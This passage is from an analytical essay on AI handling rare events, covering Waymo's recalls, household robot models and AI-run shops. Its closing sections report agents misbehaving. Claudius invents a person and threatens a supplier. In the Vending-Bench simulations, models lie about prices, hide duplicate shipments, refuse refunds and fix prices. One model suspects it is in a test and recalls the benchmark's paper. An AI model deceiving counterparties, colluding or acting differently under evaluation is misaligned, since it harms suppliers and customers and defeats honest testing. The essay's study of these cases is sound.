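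Waymo's 271 million miles fall just short of this distance, but the calculation applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo reports deaths together with serious injuries because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. At least one of its cars has been in a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in one of the other vehicles died.

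The Waymo did nothing to cause that death. But the national average counts everyone killed on the road, regardless of fault, so a like-for-like comparison has to count it too. Each death raises the distance a fleet needs:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

In June 2026, Waymo was driving more than four million miles a week. At that pace, it would reach 435 million miles around April 2027.

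Even a fleet much safer than human drivers could fail to drive 275 million miles without a death, so missing that target wouldn't show that Waymo's cars are dangerous. A fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of meeting it, and a fleet with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. The national average is also a rough standard for Waymo, because it covers freeways and country roads as well as city streets.

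The calculation also treats the fleet as one unchanging driver. Koopman points out that every software update, new vehicle and new area weakens the link between past results and future safety. Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a single update, and the company replaced that version within about three months.

### Failures that the crash rates miss

Koopman imagines a country in which driverless cars cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a crossing in a school zone. He argues that the public would reject such cars, and that a good average can hide *risk hot spots*, his term for patterns of failure that share a cause or affect a vulnerable group. He counts violations that have not yet hurt anyone among these hot spots, such as passing a stopped school bus.

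Waymo's main known failures of this kind differ in how rare the situation was and in what went wrong:

| Failure | How common the situation is | What the car perceived | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses, 2025–26 | Daily | The bus, but it misjudged what to do | Software |
| Blocking junctions in a power cut, December 2025 | Rare | The dark traffic lights | Software |
| Entering flood water, April 2026 | Rare | The water | Narrower operating domain |
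| Entering closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Routine | Sometimes not the closure | Software, then withdrawal from freeways |
| Disobeying police hand signals, 2026 | Uncommon | The officer, until something blocked the view | Software |

These cases can't show how often Waymo's cars handle a rare event correctly, because the company has no reason to file a recall when a car stops safely at the edge of a flood.

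### School buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped or slowed, then drove on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the regulator NHTSA, traces this to an August update that changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. The software already had a feature that kept cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move it.

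The car faced an everyday situation, so rarity doesn't explain this failure. It recognised the need to yield, but two parts of its software interacted badly. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. In December, the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The violations continued, and by 20 November the Austin school district had recorded 19, about 1.5 a week. According to the district, five came after Waymo assured it in a letter of 5 November that the new software was in place. Some of those five cars may not have had the update yet. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to stop driving at the start and end of the school day, but the company declined.

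In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Two or three more violations followed, and the total reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Human drivers often break the same law, and the district's cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Nobody has published how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered, so the two counts don't show which group breaks the law at a higher rate.

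One violation after the update had a different cause, an error by a remote human assistant who was meant to catch the car's mistakes. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. It sent the assistant, in Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

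In the two explained cases, the causes appear to be a conflict inside the software and a wrong answer from a person, not the end-to-end learning that Koopman suspected was to blame for the failed repairs. Most of the later incidents remain unexplained. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy had worked on 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update.

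Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That would be encouraging, but a car can illegally pass a school bus without being cited. Waymo's engineers have seen this fault many times, and it is still unclear whether their repair worked.

### A flood, a power cut and a police officer

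The clearest example of a rare event in Waymo's record is the San Antonio flood of 20 April 2026, when one of its cars detected the floodwater but drove into it anyway. The road had a speed limit of 40 miles an hour, and according to NHTSA's filing, the fault affects higher-speed roads. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with software dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have gone unnoticed for four years, until a car encountered a flooded road with a high enough speed limit.

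Waymo responded the same day by using weather rules and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May. Restricting where and when the cars drive protects passengers immediately, without the cars having to learn anything, as long as Waymo can predict where floods are likely.

A power cut on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco, and stationary Waymo cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars requested remote confirmation of what they had detected, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. To fix this, the company added software that alerts the cars when an area has lost power.

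Thousands of traffic lights failed together that day, a rare event that overloaded a backup designed for occasional questions. No single junction was especially difficult. Koopman also cites blocked junctions as an example of a car reducing its own risk by putting others at risk, such as people waiting for an ambulance.

The recall over police hand signals followed a collision at a junction. A Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver would normally remember the instruction and wait. The car may not have done so once it lost sight of the officer, although the published account doesn't describe how its software decided what to do.

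Like the road worker holding a stop sign, this situation combined familiar things in a new way. Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November 2026, about two weeks before it filed the recall. The Texas Tribune (2026) had already reported the broader problem in March, when it wrote that driverless cars in Austin had ignored police officers.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway service is the best example of a remedy that didn't last. The company carried employees and guests on freeways for more than a year before opening the service to paying customers, and tested its cars over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. Yet in April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes where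 work was under way.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes. Some cars did not recognise the construction zone, and some gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software on its cars in June and began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more did on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, calling the service an "imminent hazard to public safety". The company stopped using freeways nationwide (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Its two recalls, one over closed lanes and one over police signals, each appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488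 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes and was still working on a remedy in late November.

Road works are routine, but their layouts vary, so the car has to interpret unfamiliar arrangements of cones and signs. Failures also tended to cluster by place and day. Of the 13 events behind the first freeway recall, five happened on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day near San Francisco. The cars all run much the same software, so a layout that causes one to fail is likely to cause others to fail too.

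Waymo's confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent. If a single road closure or storm can cause several crashes at once, the true uncertainty is larger than those intervals suggest. A fleet could then go hundreds of millions of miles without a death and have several deaths in one day.

### Tesla's different approach

Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. A new service's short record can rule out frequent failures but not the rare ones that do the most harm. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet with none would need to drive about 0.9 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. For crashes causing serious injury or death, which occur at a rate of 0.17 per million miles, it would need about 18 million miles. For deaths, measured against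 the national rate, it would need 275 million.

Tesla also sells driving software to car owners, who must supervise it and can use it far outside the areas that robotaxis serve. The software is therefore used in a wider range of situations than Waymo's, but always with a person ready to take over. Waymo removed the driver by restricting where its cars go and having staff advise the cars remotely.

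METR's estimate that Tesla would take about five and a half years to gain one nine came from owners' reports of taking over from the software. Waymo's nearest equivalent is its crash rate. It had 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in its first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million, and about 46 in the next 200 million, or 0.23 per million. The rate roughly halved, a gain of about a third of a nine.

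These figures don't show which company is improving faster, because drivers take over in many situations that would never have led to a crash. Waymo's rate also includes crashes that other drivers caused, which its software can only partly prevent. And Waymo has added cities and may have revised its methods, which could account for some of the change.

### What each view can claim

The flood supports the view that rare events and unfamiliar situations limit AI, because it exposed a weakness in software that had been in use for years. The withdrawal from freeways and the continuing need for remote help, which Koopman expected, also support it. But the record contradicts a strong version of the view, in which unfamiliar events keep driverless cars more dangerous than human drivers. If there is a limit to how safe driverless cars can become on city streets, it is above the average human driver's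 level of safety as measured by injuries, and probably far above it as measured by serious injuries.

The failures so far also don't seem to have a very heavy tail. The recalls and the Austin district's count describe about 50 events: 24 school-bus violations, 24 entries into closed freeway ramps or lanes, one flood and one collision after an officer's signal. Only two kinds occurred just once, so by the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 4%. If the failures had been drawn from Koopman's 100,000 equally common kinds, almost every one would have been of a new kind.

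That 4% is probably too low. Companies and regulators notice repeated failures more easily than single ones, and many of the freeway events were not independent. Sorting failures more finely, for example by counting ramp signs and lane cones separately, could also change the figure. Still, Waymo's most visible problem has been failing to fix errors in common situations, rather than encountering unfamiliar situations.

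The best evidence for the transfer view comes from Atlanta, where the cars had few injury crashes on streets that were new to them. But Waymo prepares for each city, so general reasoning is only one possible explanation. The flood is hard to reconcile with this view, because the car detected the danger and drove on. A log of first encounters with unfamiliar situations, including the ones the cars handled well, would be stronger evidence, but Waymo's crash data contains only those that ended in a collision.

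The gradual view fits the most evidence. Crash rates fell as mileage grew, and Waymo had to do separate work for freeways after years on city streets. The view fits less well with the return of faults that Waymo had apparently repaired, because steady progress depends on lasting repairs and the June repair lasted about three months on freeways.

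## Robots in homes and workplaces they have not seen

Unlike a driverless car, which has to avoid contact, a household robot has to touch nearly everything it works with. To put a plate away, it must find the plate among other dishes, grip it firmly enough not to drop it, and open a cupboard whose door may stick. Rooms and objects differ from home to home, and small differences in weight or friction can change how hard the robot should pull.

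Robots also have far less data to learn from. The internet supplies text, and cars can record data whenever people drive them, but someone usually has to operate a robot to record it doing chores. The company Physical Intelligence had about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework when it built its model π0.5 (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0.5*, 2025). NVIDIA had 200 times as much driving data for Alpamayo.

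### How a general robot model learns

Like Alpamayo, π0.5 is a vision-language-action model, but it controls two arms and a wheeled base instead of a car. Physical Intelligence took a model already trained on images and text from the web and trained it further on robot recordings, more web data and written names for the steps of each chore. In this stage, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, such as arms fixed to tables. A final stage concentrated on household work and added examples in which a person talked a robot through a chore.

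When the robot works, π0.5 takes in camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. It writes the next step, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces about one second of movement. If o is what the robot observes, g the general request, s the written step and a the movement, the model's probabilities factor as

p(a, s | o, g) = p(a | o, s) × p(s | o, g).

The request therefore affects the movement only through the written step. Black and colleagues tested how much the writing mattered by running the trained model without having it write the steps. This version came second of the seven they compared, while one that had never trained on named steps did significantly worse. This means much of the benefit came from learning to name the steps, even if the model didn't write them while working. NVIDIA's driving tests did not include this comparison.

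The worst results came when GPT-4, which had no robot training, chose the steps. GPT-4 is now an old model, but its failure suggests that general knowledge of kitchens isn't enough without some knowledge of what the robot can do.

Robots can also improve through practice. Physical Intelligence reports that π\*0.6, which it released in November 2025, used reinforcement learning to raise success rates and speed on real tasks. Its April 2026 model, π0.7, learned partly from recordings of earlier models at work, including their failures. Ai, Amin and colleagues explain in *π0.7* that labels give each attempt's speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. These labels let the model learn from poor attempts and let operators ask it for a fast, good one. In a laundry test, adding lower-quality recordings kept improving the model when they were labeled, but could make it worse when they weren't.

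### Familiar chores in unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were absent from its training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials per task. The researchers report consistent success, but their scores include partial credit. In the dishes task, a robot earns one point for picking up each of four dishes and another for placing it in the sink, so it scores 75% if it moves three dishes and leaves one behind. Ten trials also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If each trial were scored as a success or a failure, eight successes would be consistent with a true rate from about 44% to 97%.

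To test how much the variety of homes matters, the researchers trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, using the same number of distinct examples for each. Average performance in mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control model trained on data from the test homes, so unfamiliar homes added little difficulty for these chores, all of which were in the training data.

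Wider coverage of homes explains only part of the result. A model trained only on the mobile-robot recordings from the 104 locations did much worse, and so did one trained only on recordings from the test homes. A further experiment tested what the other data contributed by having the robot pick one named object out of five and put it away, in kitchens absent from the training data. The success rates come from Physical Intelligence's own summary, *π0.5* (2025).

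| Data left out of training | Success with familiar kinds of object | Success with new kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 94% |
| Web images and text | 82% | 74% |
| Various robots in laboratories | 67% | 49% |
| Fixed arms in many homes | 57% | 31% |

The new kinds included a funnel and safety goggles. The two columns come from different sets of tasks, so the new kinds were not necessarily easier than the familiar ones.

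The fixed arms had worked in many more homes, so the large drop without their data partly reflects lost coverage. The laboratory data is better evidence of transfer because it came from different robots and included no homes, yet removing it cut success with new objects by 45 percentage points. Web data contains no robot movements. Removing it made almost no difference with familiar kinds of object but lowered success with new kinds by 20 points, which fits the transfer view.

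Black and colleagues report that the robot failed with some drawers that had unfamiliar handles and some cabinets that were physically hard for it to open. Sometimes its own arm hid the spill it was supposed to wipe, or it opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. Only the trouble with handles clearly comes from unfamiliarity, because the other failures could also happen in a kitchen where the robot had trained.

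### New chores and a different robot

A new kitchen is mostly a covariate shift, since the plates look different but still belong in the sink. The tests of π0.7 also changed the task. In the training data, robots took food from the fridge to the microwave and never the other way. π0.7 succeeded at the reverse task only with the help of a second model, which generated pictures of how the scene should look after each step. Lv and colleagues' software agents had similar trouble using familiar tools in the opposite order.

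The best evidence of transfer comes from folding shirts. Ai and colleagues had collected folding data mainly on small, light robots, and none on a pair of larger industrial arms. Their model π0.7 still folded shirts with the large arms 80% of the time. It gripped the cloth from directly above, whereas people operating the small robots had often approached it at an angle, so it wasn't just copying their movements. Ten expert operators, who were also folding shirts with the large arms for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time. Their success rate is a modest standard, because folding a shirt by controlling a robot is much harder than folding it by hand.

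Longer unfamiliar chores still required teaching. π0.7 could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, but it could when a person gave instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used those instructions to train a version that did the job about as well without a person's help. Robots may still need to be taught to use each new appliance, as the gradual view would suggest, but giving a few spoken instructions takes much less work than recording new demonstrations.

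Overall, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. The new tasks may not have been entirely new. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that such a large dataset could contain related skills under another label or as part of another chore.

They also found that removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. Coverage therefore helps transfer, because varied data gives the model more parts to recombine. Success at a familiar chore in a new room mostly shows good coverage. New objects, chores and robots are better tests of transfer, where the models have real but much less reliable ability.

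### Whether dexterity needs a sense of touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that humanoid robots will not become dexterous by training mainly on video, because video doesn't capture touch. He thinks training in more rooms can't make up for this. Video shows where a hand goes but not how hard the fingers press or whether an object is starting to slip. Two jars can look identical when one lid is loose and the other is stuck. A robot that can't feel the difference can't tell them apart, just as the traffic-light controller can't distinguish two traffic patterns that produce the same vehicle count.

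In September 2025, Brooks predicted that the first profitable use of humanoid robots "with minimal dexterity" was more than ten years away. Six months earlier, according to Scientific American, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called the gap a "few-years-away problem".

Robot-learning researchers can best reply by pointing to what their robots already do. π0.7 receives only camera images, joint positions and its instructions, yet it can make espresso, peel vegetables and fold laundry. The joint positions may also carry some information about force, since an arm that is pressing against something stops short of its target position. π0.7's training data includes many recordings of robots at work, which pair each image with the movement that followed, and video was not its main source.

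Another response is to collect better data from people. The start-up Sunday Robotics has volunteers do chores in a sensor glove that costs about $200 to make. The glove's structure and sensor layout nearly match the hand of the company's robot, Memo, according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026). Memo then practises by itself and corrects its errors. The need for a glove supports part of Brooks's argument, because the company could do without it if ordinary video were enough.

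These results count against the idea that all useful handling requires touch, but they don't settle Brooks's claim about humanoids. Physical Intelligence's robots have simple two-fingered grippers, and Memo moves on wheels. Cloth also tolerates a clumsy grip better than a wine glass does. A more direct test would be to train the same robot with and without touch sensors, then give it a task where its cameras can't help, such as finding keys at the bottom of a bag.

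### Outside tests and real customers

Physical Intelligence designed and scored its own tests, and there is little independent evidence. The closest to an outside evaluation is Multiverse Computing's report that π0.5 scored 20.5% on MolmoSpaces, a public benchmark. Multiverse had an interest in the comparison because its own compressed version of π0.5 scored 30.8%, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. The 20.5% score can't be compared directly with the results in homes, but it is a reason not to treat those results as a general success rate.

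Sunday has published the most detailed figures from real homes. In autumn 2026, it placed its robot Memo in 20 households from its waiting list, with no extra training for each home. 周 (2026) reports in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* that, over several weeks, Memo did 121 folding jobs, handled 1,860 garments, and worked without remote control 99.8% of the time.

That percentage doesn't show how often people took over. The interventions lasted less than three minutes on average. An average close to three minutes would mean someone took over about once every 25 hours of folding, while an average of 30 seconds would mean about once every four hours. The percentage also doesn't measure success, since a robot can fold a shirt badly without anyone stepping in.

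In July, the company Sunday claimed that its robot Memo folded clothes in unfamiliar homes with a success rate above 99%. According to humanoid.guide, the company tested Memo with inside-out trousers, blackout curtains, baby clothes and 8XL shirts, and knocked clothes to the floor while it worked. If the figures are right, a robot can fold clothes very reliably even when the home and the garments are unfamiliar. Sunday achieved this by narrowing the task rather than the range of homes, which fits the gradual view. The result doesn't show that Memo could load a dishwasher equally well.

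Other services depend more on people. Tau Robotics began sending humanoid robots to clean San Francisco homes for $30 an hour, but a person operates each robot remotely with some help from AI (Maxam, 2026, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*). Tau usually sends two robots. If the price covers both, the company earns $15 for each hour of an operator's time, before paying for the robots or their transport. Physical Intelligence says Weave uses its models to fold customers' laundry in homes and laundromats, and also has remote specialists who step in.

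Rojas (2026) reports in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* that delivery robots in Seoul travel 99.2% of their route without help. Staff still steer them across every road and free them when they get stuck. On a one-kilometre trip, the remaining 0.8% is eight metres, about the width of a street. Crossings are common and familiar, so staff probably help there because a mistake would be dangerous. One person may watch twenty or more robots, which saves far more labour than Tau's arrangement.

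In workplaces, Physical Intelligence's partners have used its models to cook, pack boxes and drive an unoccupied wheel loader at a site in Utah. Their difficulties included an inside-out garment, an ingredient that wouldn't stay in a scoop and a part that landed in the wrong position. In each case, developers recorded demonstrations, trained the model, tested it and used the failures to decide what to record next, according to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). One partner needed only four days of this to get a robot smoothing parts for its own assembly. That suggests a general model can greatly shorten the work needed in each field, though a working demonstration still represents only about 90% reliability. Physical Intelligence had no revenue as of October 2026, Dina (2026) reports in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*.

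*居家机器人，何时进家门？* (龚, 2026) reports that some Chinese companies are starting with hotels, laundries and care facilities, where tasks are better defined, and plan to move into homes later. In the same article, Liu Shaoshan, who directs a robotics research centre in Shenzhen, says the biggest challenge is working safely and reliably over long periods in changing homes, rather than performing any single action.

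### How reliable a household robot needs to be

The success rate a household needs depends on how many chores the robot does and what happens when it fails. Suppose a robot does 20 chores a day and one failure in 100 breaks something.

| Success rate per chore | Failures | Breakages |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 a day | One every 25 days |
| 90% | 2 a day | One every 50 days |
| 99% | 1 every 5 days | One every 16 months |
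| 99.9% | 1 every 50 days | One every 14 years |

At an 80% success rate, the top of π0.7's range for new tasks, someone would have to check the robot's work every day. At 99%, most people would probably find the robot useful for jobs where mistakes do little harm. Memo's folding jobs averaged about 15 garments, so at 99% per garment it would fold 86% of loads without a mistake, and a mistake would usually mean refolding one shirt.

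For unsupervised work across a whole home, a 99.9% success rate is a more reasonable minimum, and even that is too low for chores where a failure can injure someone. A robot that used a stove once a day and left it on once in 1,000 uses would do so about once every three years. Across a million homes, 1,000 stoves would be left on each day. Companies can keep robots away from stoves, as Waymo keeps its cars off roads that may flood, or have a person confirm that the stove is off. Either precaution reduces how much housework the robot can do alone.

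## Performance in shops, offices, clinics and forecasting

Customers may deliberately look for an AI shopkeeper's weaknesses, whereas a robot meets a sticking cupboard door by chance. People bargain, mislead, leave things out and change their minds, and they tell one another which tricks work. The earlier arithmetic of rare events assumes that each kind of surprise has a fixed frequency, which isn't true here. Suppose one ordinary request in 10,000 makes an AI shopkeeper give goods away by mistake. With 50 requests a day, that happens about once every 200 days. If one customer notices and ten colleagues each repeat the request every day, it happens ten times a day, even though the software is no worse.

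### An office shop run by Claude

The office shop that Kapoor and colleagues cite opened in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, it was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the messaging service Slack. Staff from Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety, restocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

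The shop lost money, mostly through mistakes in everyday trading. Claudius quickly found suppliers for a Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused requests for dangerous items. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

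Customers caused some of the worst losses. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's steepest loss came from buying many metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. Employees also talked Claudius into discounts and free goods. When one of them asked whether a 25% staff discount made sense if 99% of customers were staff, Claudius said it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It had followed the argument without retaining the lesson, which is the obstacle Scott Alexander suggested might hold AI back.

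The strangest failure began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When an actual employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning, it promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The episode ended after Claudius invented a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff said it had all been an April Fool's joke.

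Anthropic doesn't know exactly what triggered this episode or how Claudius recovered. A reasonable list of hazards for a snack shop would not have included it, so it supports the claim that open-ended work produces failures nobody has planned for. But one episode is not enough to usefully estimate how often such failures happen, and Sonnet 3.7 is now an old model.

### What better tools and procedures fixed

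For the second phase, Anthropic switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave it better tools. It could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers and suppliers, check prices with a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. According to Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a loss largely disappeared over the phase, even though the business had expanded to New York and London.

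One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before answering a request for it. Customers then got higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were realistic. This one rule covers tungsten cubes and every other product a customer might think of. It resembles the favourable version of Koopman's billion-mile example, in which each repair covers many kinds of surprise.

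It isn't clear how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together. Many of the employees who shopped there had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which made the shop easier to run without making Claudius harder to fool.

Adding a manager helped much less. Anthropic created a second agent, Seymour Cash, to set sales targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for each one it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Cash was a poor check on Claudius's mistakes because it ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses.

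### Customers who look for weaknesses

Claudius became good at honest trade but remained easy to manipulate. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree. Another employee then told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. This law was probably in Claude's training text, since people often cite it as a curiosity. If so, the agents had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it, and the transfer view depends on models applying such knowledge unprompted.

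When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum. Later, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted to name the new manager "Big Dawg", then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive, and the project's staff had to step in.

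Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training the model to be helpful, which led it to treat customers as a friend would. If so, new tricks would exploit the same weakness as the old ones, and fixing each trick separately would not remove that weakness.

Anthropic also let reporters at The Wall Street Journal attack both the first and second set-ups of the shop. The agent there started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, Futurism reports. The reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. Their test is fair evidence of what happens when people have the time and a reason to cheat, but weak evidence of what would happen in an average week with ordinary customers.

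By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was saying that the vending machine at Anthropic ran about as well as people could run it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He has an interest in saying so, because Andon Labs has since opened its software for running businesses to other organisations. The claim is plausible for a small shop that has had more than a year of fixes.

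### Simulated shops

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, where it can compare them under the same conditions. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock and sets prices. Drawing on its experience with real machines, the company added suppliers who overcharge or switch the goods, late deliveries, trusted suppliers who go out of business, and customers who demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

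The best balance on Vending-Bench has risen by about $822 a month, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was averaging $15,515. GPT-6 Sol came close with $14,428 and cost only $104 to run for the year, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537, while the earlier Grok 4.3 had ended with $35. Current models can make a profit even when suppliers try to exploit them.

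Several models have also begun to exploit their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the lower figures were its old prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments, and it refused most refunds. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose, so the false prices counted as lies weren't lapses of memory.

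When models competed in simulated vending, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing deals in all six of its contests, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and always rejected it. In one contest, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

A real shop that lied to suppliers and refused refunds would lose some suppliers and customers, and might end up in court. The simulation's instructions tell models that only the final balance counts, so the score rewards conduct that could ruin a real business. Profit also leaves out much of what an owner would want. The same models might behave better if the instructions mentioned honesty.

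A simulation can also make a model look worse than it would be in practice. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, came only 12th. The model suspected that it was in a test and recalled details from the paper describing it. It suspected a trap when a supplier closed and took a customer's complaint for an exam question. It also bargained weakly and placed small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. The low rank may understate how well it would run a real shop, but it would do badly there too if it mistook real complaints for test questions.

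Fable's suspicions were partly correct, because the published description of the test does mention cheating suppliers and sudden closures. Once a model has learned that list, the test no longer measures how it handles surprises. Even if a model hasn't learned it, the simulation includes only difficulties that its designers thought of, as with Koopman's simulated miles.

### A boutique, a café and fifteen websites

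Andon Labs' real businesses have done much worse than its simulated ones. In April 2026, it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique where a Claude-based agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices, hires staff and deals with suppliers. An early visitor found no sign outside, no price tags, a few copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). After five months, Luna had $60,000 left of its original $100,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to press reports collected in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

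Some of Luna's errors are small and persistent. It repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. It misheard the name of a soft drink as "lollipop". According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. One clerk told a reporter that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist, though he also called Luna a "decent manager".

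The second business is a café in Stockholm, where Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, manages human baristas. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, describes how Mona arranged electricity and internet access, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Few of these jobs have a fixed procedure, and they involved officials and companies that had never dealt with an AI manager.

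Mona had more trouble with routine ordering. It bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and on some days it ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. It ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

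Andon Labs blames some of this on memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and once an old order, such as last week's napkins, drops out of view, Mona has no record of it. A stock list that Mona had to check before each order might solve much of this problem, as Claudius's research procedure did for prices. The eggs have a different cause, because Mona apparently didn't take account of what the kitchen contained, but neither mistake required a rare event.

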